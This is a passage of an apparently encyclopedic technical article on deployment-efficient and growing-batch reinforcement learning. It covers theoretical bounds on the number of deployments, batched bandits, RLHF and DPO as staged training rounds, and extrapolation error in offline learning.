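# Deployment-efficient reinforcement learning and the alignment of language models in rounds

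## Learning from a small number of deployments

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns how to act from the results of its own actions. In deployment-efficient reinforcement learning, the agent can change its rule for choosing actions only a few times while it learns, because every change takes time or money, or puts someone at risk. This restriction is common outside simulators. Engineers who work on robots, recommendation systems and medical interventions face it in some form, as do companies that align language models, which means training them to behave as people intend. These companies release a model, gather judgements of its responses, retrain it and release it again.

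### States, actions, rewards and policies

*Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (Gazi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard setup for systems that interact with people. The agent observes a state, selects an action and receives a reward, and the environment then moves to a new state. In a news app that recommends articles one after another, the action is the article the app shows next. The state should be the reader's interests, but nobody can observe those, so *MBCAL* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2019), a paper from the Chinese search company Baidu, uses the history of items shown and the reader's reaction to each. The reward is a number assigned to the reaction, which in the paper's example is 0 for a skip, 1 for a click and 5 for a click with a thumbs up.

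A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses actions, written $\pi(a \mid s)$: the probability of taking action $a$ in state $s$. The return is the total reward over a whole sequence of steps, usually with a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A reader who clicks, then skips, then gives a thumbs up yields a return of $1 + 0.9 \times 0 + 0.81 \times 5 = 5.05$ when $\gamma$ is 0.9. Learning means searching for the policy with the highest expected return, which Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, write as

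$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t}\, r(s_t, a_t)\right].$$

The sum matters because one recommendation affects the next. Wang and colleagues point out that a run of overlapping articles can quickly bore a reader, while a new topic may awaken an interest whose benefits appear several steps later. An app that optimized only for the next click would miss both effects.

Now suppose that the company replaces the app's policy once a month. On the first of the month engineers install a policy and then leave it alone. The app logs every state, action and reward, and at the end of the month the engineers train a new policy on the logs. Putting one fixed policy into use and collecting a batch of data with it is a deployment, and a full cycle of deploying, collecting and retraining is a round. The policy that produced the data is the behaviour policy. The policy now in use, which a new one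 must not fall below, is the baseline policy. In the monthly app these are often the same policy in two roles. (Usage varies a little: Gazi and colleagues speak of a deployment even when the algorithm goes on learning while it is in use.)

### Online, offline and growing-batch learning

In online reinforcement learning, the app would update its policy after every recommendation, or every few, and collect the next data with the updated policy. Some online methods learn only from on-policy data, which the current policy has just produced, and discard it after each update. Others store all their data in a buffer and reuse it. Both kinds keep changing the policy that chooses the reader's recommendations.

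In offline reinforcement learning, the other extreme, the learner gets a fixed dataset and collects nothing more. In *Tree-Based Batch Mode Reinforcement Learning*, Ernst, Geurts and Wehenkel (2005) worked with a set of records, each holding a state, an action, a reward and the next state. Suppose the app's logs contain only a handful of cases in which the old policy showed long investigative pieces to sports fans, and by luck most of those readers liked them. A learner may then greatly overestimate the value of such pieces, and a policy that picks whatever has the highest estimated value will pick them constantly. An online learner would show a few, see the skips and correct its estimate, but an offline learner cannot collect the data it would need to do this. How far its policy can safely depart from the old one depends on coverage, which is how well the data represent the actions a better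 policy would take.

Growing-batch reinforcement learning lies between offline and fully online learning, and the monthly app is an example of it. *Knowledge Transfer from Teachers to Learners in Growing-Batch Reinforcement Learning* (Emedom-Nnamdi, Friesen and colleagues, 2023) describes round $k$ as follows. The fixed policy $\pi_{k-1}$ interacts with the environment and fills a dataset $D_k$. The learner merges $D_k$ with all earlier datasets and trains $\pi_k$ on the union, without interacting with the environment. Then $\pi_k$ is deployed. There are few rounds, each with a large batch of data. Actions whose value the learner overestimates are tested in the environment, but only in the next round. The paper notes that growing-batch agents still tend to perform worse than fully online ones because their data have less coverage. However, the time between deployments lets people examine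 a candidate policy before it reaches anyone.

Pooling data from all past deployments biases a learner's estimates of whatever has changed, while starting afresh each time wastes observations that are still good. *Adaptive Memory for Online Reinforcement Learning under Sparse Model Changes* (Maity, Modak and Toso, 2026) studies this problem in an environment that stays fixed during each deployment but may change between deployments, as readers' tastes might from month to month. Its algorithm decides separately for each state and action how much old data to use, starting with the newest batch and adding older ones one at a time. If at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the environment's entries changes between deployments, and $\varepsilon$ is small enough relative to the number of states, the algorithm needs only the most recent deployments, and the number it needs is proportional to $1/\varepsilon$.

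The middle regime predates its current names. In the mid-1990s researchers analysed semi-batch versions of Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action in each state. These versions accumulated changes to their estimates over a fixed number of steps and then applied them all at once. The usual reference for growing-batch learning is the chapter on batch reinforcement learning by Lange, Gabel and Riedmiller in *Reinforcement Learning* (2012), edited by Wiering and van Otterlo. Others have since called much the same loop multi-batch, iterative batch or, in *What Matters for Batch Online Reinforcement Learning in Robotics?* (2025), "batch online RL". By 2019 the loop was a fair description of industrial practice. In *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester observe that a first learned policy often trains on the logs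 of whatever it replaces, such as human operators or an older controller, and that each later policy can train on the logs of its predecessor.

### The measure: deployments and samples

The regime lacked a measure for comparing methods until Matsushima, Furuta and colleagues (2020) introduced deployment efficiency in *Deployment-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Model-Based Offline Optimization*. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Deployment-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, credit them with coining the term. An algorithm that collects data $I$ times, each time using one policy to gather $B$ samples, has made $I$ deployments and used $I \times B$ samples. Sample efficiency, the older measure, is based on $I \times B$, while deployment efficiency is based only on $I$. A method is more deployment-efficient if it needs fewer distinct data-collecting policies to learn the task.

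A method can be sample-efficient and still need a huge number of deployments. Soft actor-critic (SAC), a widely used online method, is considered sample-efficient, but it updates its policy after every sample, so $B = 1$. Matsushima and colleagues put its count at half a million to a million deployments on standard simulated-robot tasks. (The lower figure depends on the task, and elsewhere in the paper it is 100,000.) A method that makes 5 deployments of 200,000 samples each also uses a million samples, but it deploys only five policies. Matsushima and colleagues ran experiments at this scale, with 5 to 10 deployments, using their own algorithm, BREMEN. At one replacement a month, the news app would need five months for five deployments and more than 41,000 years for half a million.

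In a simulator none of this matters, since deploying a new policy only means changing numbers in memory. Gazi and colleagues give the example of an agent that trained entirely in simulation and then, as a fixed controller, beat champion human players at the racing game Gran Turismo. That worked because the simulator was faithful and the essentials of the game did not change from race to race. Systems that deal with people usually have neither a faithful simulator nor such stable conditions.

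$I$ is a crude measure. It counts a tiny adjustment and a complete overhaul as one deployment each, so most of SAC's million "deployments" are steps that a human reviewer could hardly tell apart. It also ignores $B$, so a method could achieve a low $I$ by using absurdly large batches. Huang and colleagues prevent this with deployment complexity, which counts deployments when each batch has a fixed, polynomial size. They also distinguish the idea from earlier theoretical work on "switching cost", in which the algorithm decides as it goes when to change policy. They argue that a recommendation service could rarely do that, because preparing a new policy takes so long that an immediate switch is impractical even when the data are ready.

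### What a deployment costs

Huang and colleagues write that installing a new policy on a robot usually involves work on the hardware and long waits, whereas letting an installed policy gather more data takes comparatively little labour. Robots may also be fragile and expensive, and Dulac-Arnold and colleagues add that a team often has only one. A team with one robot cannot run many copies in parallel the way it could in simulation.

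In other settings, such as recommendation, teaching or treatment, much of the burden of deployment is getting approval, because a new policy has to pass internal tests before release. System owners usually set a minimum level of performance, and they often decide whether to give researchers access based on how well the first policy does. Matsushima and colleagues observe that methods designed for safe learning often lose their guarantees in practice when they use neural networks, so people have to validate each policy before it is released. The need for approval can also change the problem itself. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a budget hotel chain that got its system into use only after reducing the action to a single discount that its managers could interpret.

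In health care, the risks of experimenting fall on patients. Gazi and colleagues discuss phone-based health interventions, where an algorithm decides when to send a prompt based on data such as heart rate or reported stress. Trying an untested option may harm a person, or merely annoy them until they delete the app. This also reduces the data collected. Huang and colleagues note that in a treatment with several stages, patients who get no benefit from the first stage may refuse to continue, and then no one learns what works in the second.

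*Multi-batch Reinforcement Learning* (Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2019) models the same worry for services that depend on voluntary users. Each user's experience in one round determines how many users that person brings to the next, counting themselves. If the average settles below one, the user base almost surely shrinks to nothing and the learner stops receiving data, while if it settles above one, the user base has some chance of growing geometrically. Starting from 10,000 users, five rounds at an average of 0.8 leave about 3,300. An online system could fix a bad policy within minutes, but the monthly app keeps it until the next release. Too much caution is also a problem, because a policy that tries nothing new produces little data worth learning from in the next round. The model is simplified, since it assumes that people respond only to their latest experience, but it shows why growing-batch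 learners cannot treat the size of the next batch as given.

### The same loop in language models

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model against a reward learned from people's preferences. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe the version that produced OpenAI's InstructGPT. They began with a model that had already trained on human-written examples. It produced several responses to each prompt, and a team of about 40 contractors ranked between four and nine of them at a time; nine responses give 36 pairwise preferences. A second network, the reward model, then learned to predict which response of a pair people prefer. To turn preferences into scores, the method relies on the Bradley–Terry model, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*,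 also adopt. It gives the chance that people prefer the first of two responses as

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_1 - r_2)}},$$

where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the scores of the two responses; in full, $r(x, y)$ is the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$. Equal scores mean an even chance that people prefer either one. A lead of one point means a 73 per cent chance, a lead of two points 88 per cent. Finally the language model wrote fresh responses, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusted the language model to maximise

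$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

The second term holds the model near a reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, here the model as it stood before this last stage. KL divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. For language models, it is the average of $\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$ over responses that the trained model produces (*DMoERM*, 2024). If the reference splits its probability evenly between two responses and the trained model gives them 90 and 10 per cent, the divergence is about 0.37. If the two models agree exactly, it is zero. The factor $\beta$ sets how strongly the model is penalised for moving away from the reference. Rafailov and colleagues explain that this penalty keeps the model's responses among the kinds on which the reward model is accurate, and stops the model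 from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers. Without the penalty, training is prone to overoptimisation, in which the learned reward keeps rising after true quality has stopped improving.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) drops the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from a known result: the policy that maximises the penalised objective is the reference policy with each response reweighted by $\exp(r/\beta)$. They solve that equation for the reward, which comes out as $\beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two scores, so the extra term cancels, and what remains is a loss that compares the preferred response $y_w$ with the rejected one $y_l$:

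$$-\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right],$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Training on this loss raises the probability of preferred responses and lowers that of rejected ones, most strongly where the model currently ranks the pair wrongly. The standard recipe samples pairs from the reference model, has people label them, and then trains on that fixed dataset. In the vocabulary of the three regimes, this is offline learning. Often the developer does not even collect the data but reuses a public set of preferences, in which case some other model was the behaviour policy.

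The parts of the two loops line up as follows.

| Growing-batch learning | Monthly news app | Language-model alignment |
|---|---|---|
| State | Articles shown so far and the reader's reactions | Prompt |
| Action | Next article | Whole response |
| Reward | Skip, click or thumbs up | Score learned from preference labels |
| Behaviour policy | Last month's recommender | Model that wrote the labelled responses |
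| Batch | One month of logs | One collection of labelled comparisons |
| Offline retraining | Training on stored logs | RLHF against a fixed reward model, or DPO on stored pairs |
| Limit on policy change | Penalty for leaving the old policy | KL penalty towards the reference policy |

Two rows of the table need explanation. InstructGPT's training treats each prompt and response as a complete episode, so the return is a single reward, without the delayed effects that complicate the news app's problem. The bigger difference is in the reward row. The app observes real clicks, while the language model is trained on a reward model's predictions of what people would prefer. During the reinforcement-learning stage, the language model changes thousands of times and keeps producing new responses. This resembles online learning, but the new responses are scored only by the reward model, which was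 trained on an earlier batch of human judgements. When human judgement is the scarce resource, $I$ should therefore count the distinct models whose responses people have labelled.

By that count, InstructGPT used few deployments. Ouyang and colleagues say that collecting comparisons and retraining "can be iterated continuously", with new comparisons drawn from the current best policy, but most of their comparisons came from models trained only on human examples, and a smaller share came from models already trained with reinforcement learning. Many of the prompts came from customers trying earlier InstructGPT models in OpenAI's Playground, a web interface, but contractors judged the responses.

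Staged alignment training proceeds in rounds, with data collection and checks between them. RLHF fits this definition when developers gather new comparisons from each retrained model and test it before it replaces the last. DPO also fits when each round uses new preference pairs from the latest model. ReST, a 2023 method, alternates between data generation and offline training, a design that comes directly from growing-batch learning. A single DPO run on a downloaded dataset does not fit, because training ends before anyone has judged a response from the new model.

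## How few deployments can suffice in theory

A company that replaces its policy once a month might accept a year of learning, but not a century. Huang and colleagues asked how low the number of deployments can go, and stated the question precisely enough for a proof. An agent acts in episodes of $H$ steps, and $H$ is called the horizon. The learner makes $K$ deployments and collects at most $N$ trajectories in each, where a trajectory is the full record of one episode. It then outputs a policy $\pi_K$ that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, must satisfy

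$$J(\pi_K) \ge \max_{\pi} J(\pi) - \varepsilon.$$

Such a policy is $\varepsilon$-optimal, meaning its expected return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible. An algorithm has deployment complexity $K$ if it can guarantee this after $K$ deployments in every environment of a given class. $N$ may be large, but it must be polynomial in the problem size, $1/\varepsilon$ and $\log(1/\delta)$, and the learner must choose it before the first deployment.

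Without the limit on $N$, one deployment would always be enough. The learner could deploy a random mixture of exponentially many policies, enough to guarantee that at least one is near-optimal. Or it could choose every action at random and then use importance sampling, which reweights the recorded returns to estimate other policies' expected returns. Both methods need a number of trajectories that grows exponentially with $H$, so neither is feasible for long tasks.

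The class of environments in these results is the linear Markov decision process, or linear MDP. In any Markov decision process the next state depends only on the current state and action. A linear MDP also comes with a known list of $d$ numbers, the features $\phi(s,a)$, for each state and action, and both the transition probabilities and the rewards are linear in them:

$$P_h(s' \mid s,a) = \langle \phi(s,a), \mu_h(s') \rangle, \qquad r_h(s,a) = \langle \phi(s,a), \theta_h \rangle.$$

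The learner does not know $\mu_h$ or $\theta_h$, which can differ from step to step. In a news app, the features might describe an article's topic, its length and its overlap with what the reader has just seen. There can be infinitely many states, but at each step the learner needs data only along $d$ directions. Yin, Wang and Wang (2025) point out in *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* that an ordinary table of $S$ states and $A$ actions is the special case with one feature per state-action pair, so that $d = S \times A$.

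### The information frontier

Suppose a task has 30 steps with 10 possible actions at each step, and only one sequence of actions succeeds. A wrong action at any step leads to a dead end that the agent can recognize. In the first deployment, the agent has no data to learn from, so it acts at random.

A random trajectory gets its first $L$ actions right with probability $10^{-L}$. Out of a million random trajectories, about ten get the first five actions right and about one gets the first six right. The chance that any of them gets the first seven right is at most one in ten. The first deployment therefore reveals roughly the first six actions and almost nothing about the rest. The second deployment can play those six and randomise from there, which reveals the actions up to about step 12. About five deployments cover the whole task.

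More data per deployment helps, but slowly, because each further step costs ten times as many trajectories.

| Trajectories per deployment | Steps gained per deployment | Deployments for 30 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 15 |
| 1 million | 6 | 5 |
| 10 billion | 10 | 3 |
| $10^{15}$ | 15 | 2 |
| $10^{30}$ | 30 | 1 |

A fully online learner would need at most 270 trajectories here, while the learner with five deployments uses five million. The online learner could try one action at a time and would have to rule out at most nine wrong ones per step, but it might change its policy after nearly every trajectory.

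Huang and colleagues prove their lower bound with an environment much like this one. Each layer, meaning the set of states the agent can occupy at a given step, contains one core state with $d$ actions. One of these actions leads to the next core state, and the others lead to states from which the agent has no more choices to make. Near the end, one state offers a slightly better chance of a final reward than its neighbours, $0.5+\varepsilon$ instead of $0.5$, and a near-optimal policy has to find it. Whatever policy the learner deploys first, its chance of reaching layer $L$ is at most $N/d^{L-1}$, averaged over the possible positions of the core states. Each later deployment can push the frontier forward by a similar amount. Hence for any algorithm there is an environment in which it fails with probability at least $1/(2e)$, about 18 per cent, unless

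$$K > \frac{H-2}{2\lceil \log_d (NH) \rceil}.$$

Up to logarithmic factors, this bound is of order $H$. Its constants are loose, so with 10 actions, 30 steps and a million trajectories, the right-hand side is only 1.75, which rules out a single deployment but not two. The theorem does show that, for any polynomial batch size, the number of deployments needed grows without limit as tasks get longer.

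The bound is higher for deterministic policies, which always choose the same action in the same state. In the 30-step task, a million trajectories under a deterministic policy are a million copies of one sequence, and they rule out at most one action. Finding the full sequence could take 270 deployments, however large the batches. Huang and colleagues show that the general bound is of order $dH$: unless $K$ exceeds $(d-1)(H-1)/2$, the algorithm fails in some environment with probability at least 1/10, even with unlimited data per deployment. A linear MDP has about $dH$ independent directions to explore, and a deterministic policy explores only about one per deployment. A randomised experiment that gives different users different policies counts as one deployment of a mixture, so an organisation that can run such experiments may need fewer deployments by a factor of about $d$.

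The lower bound still depends on $H$ when the rules are the same at every step. Huang and colleagues showed this by making the step number part of the state, which turns their hard environments into ones with constant rules. For arbitrary policies, the bound then becomes the smaller of $d$ and $H$, again up to logarithms. Their example is the Atari game Breakout, where the rules never change but a player cannot see a nearly cleared wall without first playing well enough to clear most of it. Earlier work had found that long tasks do not need many more samples than one-step tasks, but this result rules out a similar finding for deployments.

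The same structure appears when many agents explore in parallel and pool their data between phases. *The Horizon Threshold in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reward-Free Exploration* (2026) proves that polynomially many agents suffice with $H$ phases, and uses a hidden key of $H$ actions to show that exponentially many are needed with far fewer phases. The lower bound rises gradually as the number of phases falls, and at $H/2$ phases it is still only about $A^2/H$ agents.

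### Exploring one layer at a time

The frontier argument also suggests exploring the first step thoroughly, then the second, and so on. Huang and colleagues give two algorithms that work this way.

Their algorithm for deterministic policies explores one layer $h$ at a time. It estimates the value of each action from the stored data and adds a bonus for feature directions on which it has little data. It then deploys the policy with the highest estimated value, bonuses included, and acts arbitrarily after layer $h$. After collecting the batch, it computes how much uncertainty remained along the trajectories. It stays on the same layer if the uncertainty is still high and otherwise moves to the next. A large batch along one direction provides enough data on that direction, so each layer takes a number of deployments proportional to $d$, and the total is of order $dH$, which matches the lower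 bound. Using more deployments reduces the data needed. With about $2dH$ deployments the proof requires batches of order $H^9 d^6/\varepsilon^4$, and with $6dH$ this falls to $H^5 d^{3.6}/\varepsilon^{2.4}$, ignoring logarithmic factors.

The algorithm for arbitrary policies needs only $H$ deployments, one per layer. Before each deployment, it must find a mixture of policies that will cover all $d$ directions of the next layer. It uses the data on earlier layers to predict which features a candidate policy would meet. It looks for a policy that would reach the least-covered direction, adds it to the mixture, and repeats until no reachable direction remains poorly covered. The 30-step task therefore takes 30 deployments, compared with about five for the learner that jumps six steps at a time. This difference is the logarithmic factor between the upper and lower bounds.

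The second algorithm needs many trajectories when some direction is hard to reach. Its guarantee depends on a reachability coefficient $\nu_{\min}$, which measures how well any policy can cover the hardest direction. One term in the trajectory count grows as $1/\nu_{\min}^{14}$, so a coefficient of 0.1 multiplies that term by $10^{14}$.

*Near-Optimal Deployment Efficiency in Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Qiao and Wang, 2022) keeps the $H$ deployments but needs much less data. It studies reward-free exploration, where the learner first collects data without seeing any rewards and must then produce an $\varepsilon$-optimal policy for whatever reward function it receives. The second algorithm of Huang and colleagues is also reward-free. If the news app's owners later decided to reward reading time instead of clicks, they could train on the old logs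 without a new deployment, as long as the new reward was linear in the features.

Qiao and Wang choose the policy for each layer with a tool from the statistics of experiments called G-optimal design. In the classical version, an experimenter picks the measurements that make the least accurate prediction as accurate as possible. A reinforcement learner cannot pick measurements directly, since a policy only makes some features more likely than others. Qiao and Wang therefore look for the mixture $\pi_0$ that minimises

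$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\phi^{\top} \left(\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\phi\phi^{\top}]\right)^{-1} \phi\right].$$

For a given policy $\pi$, the expression measures how uncertain the learner would still be, after collecting data with $\pi_0$, about the features that $\pi$ encounters. If some mixture of policies reaches every feature direction, then some mixture provably brings the maximum over $\pi$ down to $d$ or less. One well-chosen policy per layer is therefore enough.

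Qiao and Wang's algorithm needs on the order of $d^2H^5/\varepsilon^2$ trajectories in total, up to logarithms. The difficulty of reaching a direction affects only lower-order terms, and the algorithm does not have to know it in advance. With $d=10$, $H=30$, at most one unit of reward per step and $\varepsilon=3$, the formula gives 270 million trajectories, or 9 million per deployment, before constants. The best lower bound they cite is of order $d^2H^2/\varepsilon^2$, so their total is optimal in $d$ and $\varepsilon$ but may be too high by a factor of up to $H^3$.

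These algorithms are all far from being usable software. Qiao and Wang's algorithm compares every policy in a finite set whose size grows exponentially with $d^2$. Yin and colleagues write that algorithms in this area are mostly computationally inefficient, even when states and actions fit in a small table. Huang and colleagues describe their own algorithms as computationally efficient, but these need more data.

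### Switching cost and batched bandits

Older work on limited policy changes had a different goal. It measured regret, the total return lost during learning compared with playing the best policy from the start:

$$\text{Regret}(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left( J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_t) \right).$$

Good online learners keep regret over $T$ episodes to order $\sqrt{T}$, so the average regret per episode shrinks towards zero. Researchers then asked how rarely a learner can change its policy and still do as well.

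Switching cost is the number of times the policy changes. The learner may check its data after every trajectory and switch at any time. *Regret-Optimal Q-Learning with Low Cost for Single-Agent and Federated Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zheng and Xue, 2025) uses a typical trigger. After the early visits, its single-agent algorithm switches when the new visits to some combination of state, action and step reach a fraction $1/(H(H+1))$ of all the earlier ones. A count that must grow by a fixed proportion before each switch can trigger only about $\log T$ switches by the time it reaches $T$.

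Unlike Huang and colleagues, Yin and colleagues see a practical use for switching on demand, because monitoring a few statistics may take far fewer resources than deploying a new policy. They distinguish switching cost from batch complexity, which counts batches when the learner may look at its data only at checkpoints set in advance. Deployment complexity is stricter still because it also requires equal-sized batches.

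The simplest case is the bandit problem, which is reinforcement learning with $H=1$: the learner picks one of several actions, called arms, receives a reward and starts again. In Esfandiari, Karbasi and colleagues (2020), in *Regret Bounds for Batched Bandits*, the learner commits to a whole list of pulls and sees the rewards only when the list is finished. With $m$ batches for $T$ pulls, their algorithm plays each remaining arm about $T^{i/m}$ times in batch $i$, then drops every arm whose average is clearly below the best. Its regret is at most proportional to

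$$T^{1/m} \log(T) \sum_{i} \frac{1}{\Delta_i},$$

where $\Delta_i$ is the gap between the best arm's mean reward and that of a worse arm $i$. For a million pulls the factor $T^{1/m}$ is 1,000 with two batches, 10 with six and below 3 with fourteen. After about $\log T$ batches, further ones hardly help.

About $\log\log T$ batches are enough to keep regret to order $\sqrt{T}$, whatever the gaps between the arms' expected rewards. Once each remaining arm has had $t$ pulls, the surviving arms can trail the best by only about $1/\sqrt{t}$, so a next batch of $t'$ pulls adds about $t'/\sqrt{t}$ to the regret. That amount stays near $\sqrt{T}$ if $t' = \sqrt{T t}$, so batch sizes can grow as $T^{1/2}, T^{3/4}, T^{7/8}$ and so on. A million pulls would be split into batches of about 1,000, 32,000, 178,000 and 422,000, with a fifth batch for the remainder.

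This schedule works because the first batch is tiny. With five equal batches, the learner would make 200,000 pulls before it had any results to learn from. Qiao and Wang conclude that no online learner with optimal regret can be deployment-efficient. Deployment complexity does not limit how badly the intermediate policies perform, and in a clinic bad policies would harm patients. Huang and colleagues sketch a variant with a safety constraint, Safe DE-RL, but leave its definition open.

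The low counts also depend on stable rewards. Esfandiari and colleagues prove that if an adversary can set the rewards arbitrarily at each pull, regret over $T$ pulls in $m$ batches is at least of order $T/m$. With 10 arms, matching the regret of the best sequential learner then takes at least about $\sqrt{T/10}$ batches, or roughly 316 for a million pulls.

With longer horizons, $H$ returns to the bounds. In the table, $T$ is the total amount of interaction, and the entries leave out constants.

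| Setting | What it counts | When the policy may change | Number needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment complexity, linear MDP | Deployments of equal size | After $N$ trajectories, with $N$ chosen in advance | At least $H/\log_d(NH)$; $H$ suffice with mixtures |
| Batched bandit, regret in terms of gaps | Batches | At the end of a batch | At least $\log T/\log\log T$; $\log T$ suffice |
| Batched bandit, regret near $\sqrt{T}$ | Batches | At the end of a batch | $\log\log T$ suffice |
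| Switching cost, tabular MDP | Policy changes | After any trajectory | $HSA\log\log T$ |
| Batch complexity, tabular MDP | Batches | At checkpoints set in advance | At least $H/\log T + \log\log T$; $H+\log\log T$ suffice |
| Switching cost, linear MDP | Policy changes | After any trajectory | At least $dH\log\log T$; $dH\log T$ suffice |

The main gap is in the last row. Yin and colleagues and, later the same year, *A Tutorial* (Che, 2025) list as an open problem whether a learner can achieve regret of order $\sqrt{T}$ in linear MDPs with $\log\log T$ changes. For richer classes of environment, Yin and colleagues report only $\log T$ results.

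In the tabular case, a guarantee can have a good growth rate and still require too much experience to be useful. Zhang and colleagues have the first model-free method, meaning one that does not store an estimate of the environment's transition probabilities, to combine near-optimal regret, about $\log T$ switches, and a burn-in that grows only linearly with $S$ and $A$. Burn-in is the amount of experience needed before the regret guarantee applies, here of order $SAH^{10}$. With 10 states, 10 actions and 10 steps, that is $10^{12}$ steps. An earlier method with the same regret and few switches needed about $10^{38}$. Practice also lags behind the theory. Che notes that deep-learning methods designed to reuse their data heavily still change policy almost as often as they collect a sample.

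### When a good starting policy escapes the bounds

The lower bounds apply to the worst environment in a class and a learner that starts with no data. Huang and colleagues suggest that fewer deployments could be enough when the rules are the same at every step and either episodes start from states spread across the whole environment or every state can be reached within the first few steps. In either case, the learner would not have to master the early steps before it could observe the later ones. Their algorithms do not assume either condition, because such conditions often fail to hold and can make exploration trivial.

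A good starting policy has a similar effect. Suppose that in the 30-step task a human operator chooses the right action 90 per cent of the time at each step. About 4 per cent of the operator's trajectories then succeed, or some 42,000 in a million, so one batch is enough to learn the whole sequence. If the operator is right only half the time, the best of a million trajectories gets about the first 20 steps right, and two deployments should be enough instead of five.

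The relevant condition from the theory of offline reinforcement learning is single-policy coverage. In Che's version, no state-action pair may be more than $C$ times as likely under a good policy as in the data. At the last step of the task, $C$ is about 24 for data from the operator who is right 90 per cent of the time, and $10^{30}$ for data from random actions. In a linear MDP with a moderate $C$, a learner can match the good policy from one fixed dataset, with an error that shrinks as one over the square root of the amount of data. The learner has to be pessimistic, lowering its value estimates for actions that are rare in the data.

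The guarantee is only that the learner will do about as well as a policy the data cover, so improving on every covered policy still requires exploration. The guarantee also depends on the linear structure. Che describes a weaker assumption, under which the value of every policy is linear in the features but the transitions need not be. In that case, the learner can need on the order of $(d/2)^H$ samples even when the data span every feature direction.

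The bounds are consistent with the 5 to 10 deployments that Matsushima and colleagues used on simulated robots. Controlling those robots was probably easier than finding a hidden sequence, because a partly correct movement already earns some reward, which helps the learner work out how to improve. But Huang and colleagues warn against concluding from such experiments that a constant number of deployments is enough in general.

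For language models, the lower limit on the number of rounds depends on what counts as a step. If a whole response is one action, as in InstructGPT's training, $H$ is 1 and the frontier argument gives no lower limit. This setting is closer to batched bandits, in particular batched dueling bandits, where the only feedback is which of two arms won.

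## Limiting how far a policy moves between deployments

A learner that may deploy only five policies has to make large changes between deployments, and it has to compute them offline from data that earlier policies collected. The provable algorithms can do this because, in a linear MDP, the uncertainty of their estimates can be calculated for any action. There is no equivalent calculation for neural networks, and a learner that relies on their estimates can end up with a worse policy than the one it started from. The usual remedy is to keep the new policy close to one that the data cover well.

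### Errors outside the data

Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, gave the problem its name, extrapolation error: the learner assigns unrealistic values to states and actions that its data do not contain. Q-learning spreads such errors. To estimate the value of an action, it adds the recorded reward to the estimated value of what comes next:

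$$r + \gamma\, Q(s', \pi(s')).$$

The next state $s'$ is in the data, but the action $\pi(s')$ that the new policy would take there may not be, so the network has to extrapolate its value. If that estimate is too high, the network also overestimates the value of the action that led to $s'$, and the error spreads back to earlier steps in the task. As with the news app's investigative pieces, the policy then favours the actions whose values are overestimated.

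Missing data are the main cause, but Fujimoto and colleagues list two others. When outcomes are random, a batch holds only a sample of what can follow an action, which gives a biased picture of the environment. Training also fits the network best to situations common in the batch, which may be rare under the new policy. Reweighting the data can correct this mismatch, but only if the batch includes the situations the new policy will meet.

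Their experiments used Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, and DDPG, a standard learning method. In one, two agents trained side by side with the same algorithm on the same data. They differed only in their initial networks and their roles. One agent chose the actions, and the other just learned from the records. The second agent did much worse in every trial, because only the first could try the actions it overrated and correct its estimates. In another experiment, the agent learned from a million steps by an expert. Its policy soon shifted toward actions the expert never took, and its value estimates diverged. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) found much the same on Atari games, where existing methods did worse than the policy that had collected their data.

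A learner can avoid guessing the values of untried actions by training a model of the environment and practising inside it, but the model's predictions are also unreliable away from the data. If the model wrongly predicts that some odd kick sends the robot flying forward, a policy trained on imagined movement is likely to discover the kick. *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes "pockets" of a learned model that give consistently high returns. When the researchers trained policies purely to exploit such a model, some of the imagined movements overlapped with the real data, but others lay where there was little data.

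### From mixed policies to KL limits

Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, studied how much a policy can lose when it follows inaccurate estimates. They multiply returns by $1-\gamma$, so that every value lies between 0 and the maximum reward $R$. If value estimates are off by at most $\varepsilon$, a policy that always takes the best-looking action can be worse than the old policy by up to

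$$\frac{2\gamma\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$ and an error of 1 per cent of $R$, this comes to $1.98R$, more than the whole range of possible values. The guarantee can therefore be vacuous even when the estimates are nearly right everywhere.

Their alternative, conservative policy iteration, only partly adopts the new policy. If $\pi'$ is the policy that looks best, the learner moves to the mixture

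$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid s) = (1-\alpha)\,\pi(a \mid s) + \alpha\,\pi'(a \mid s).$$

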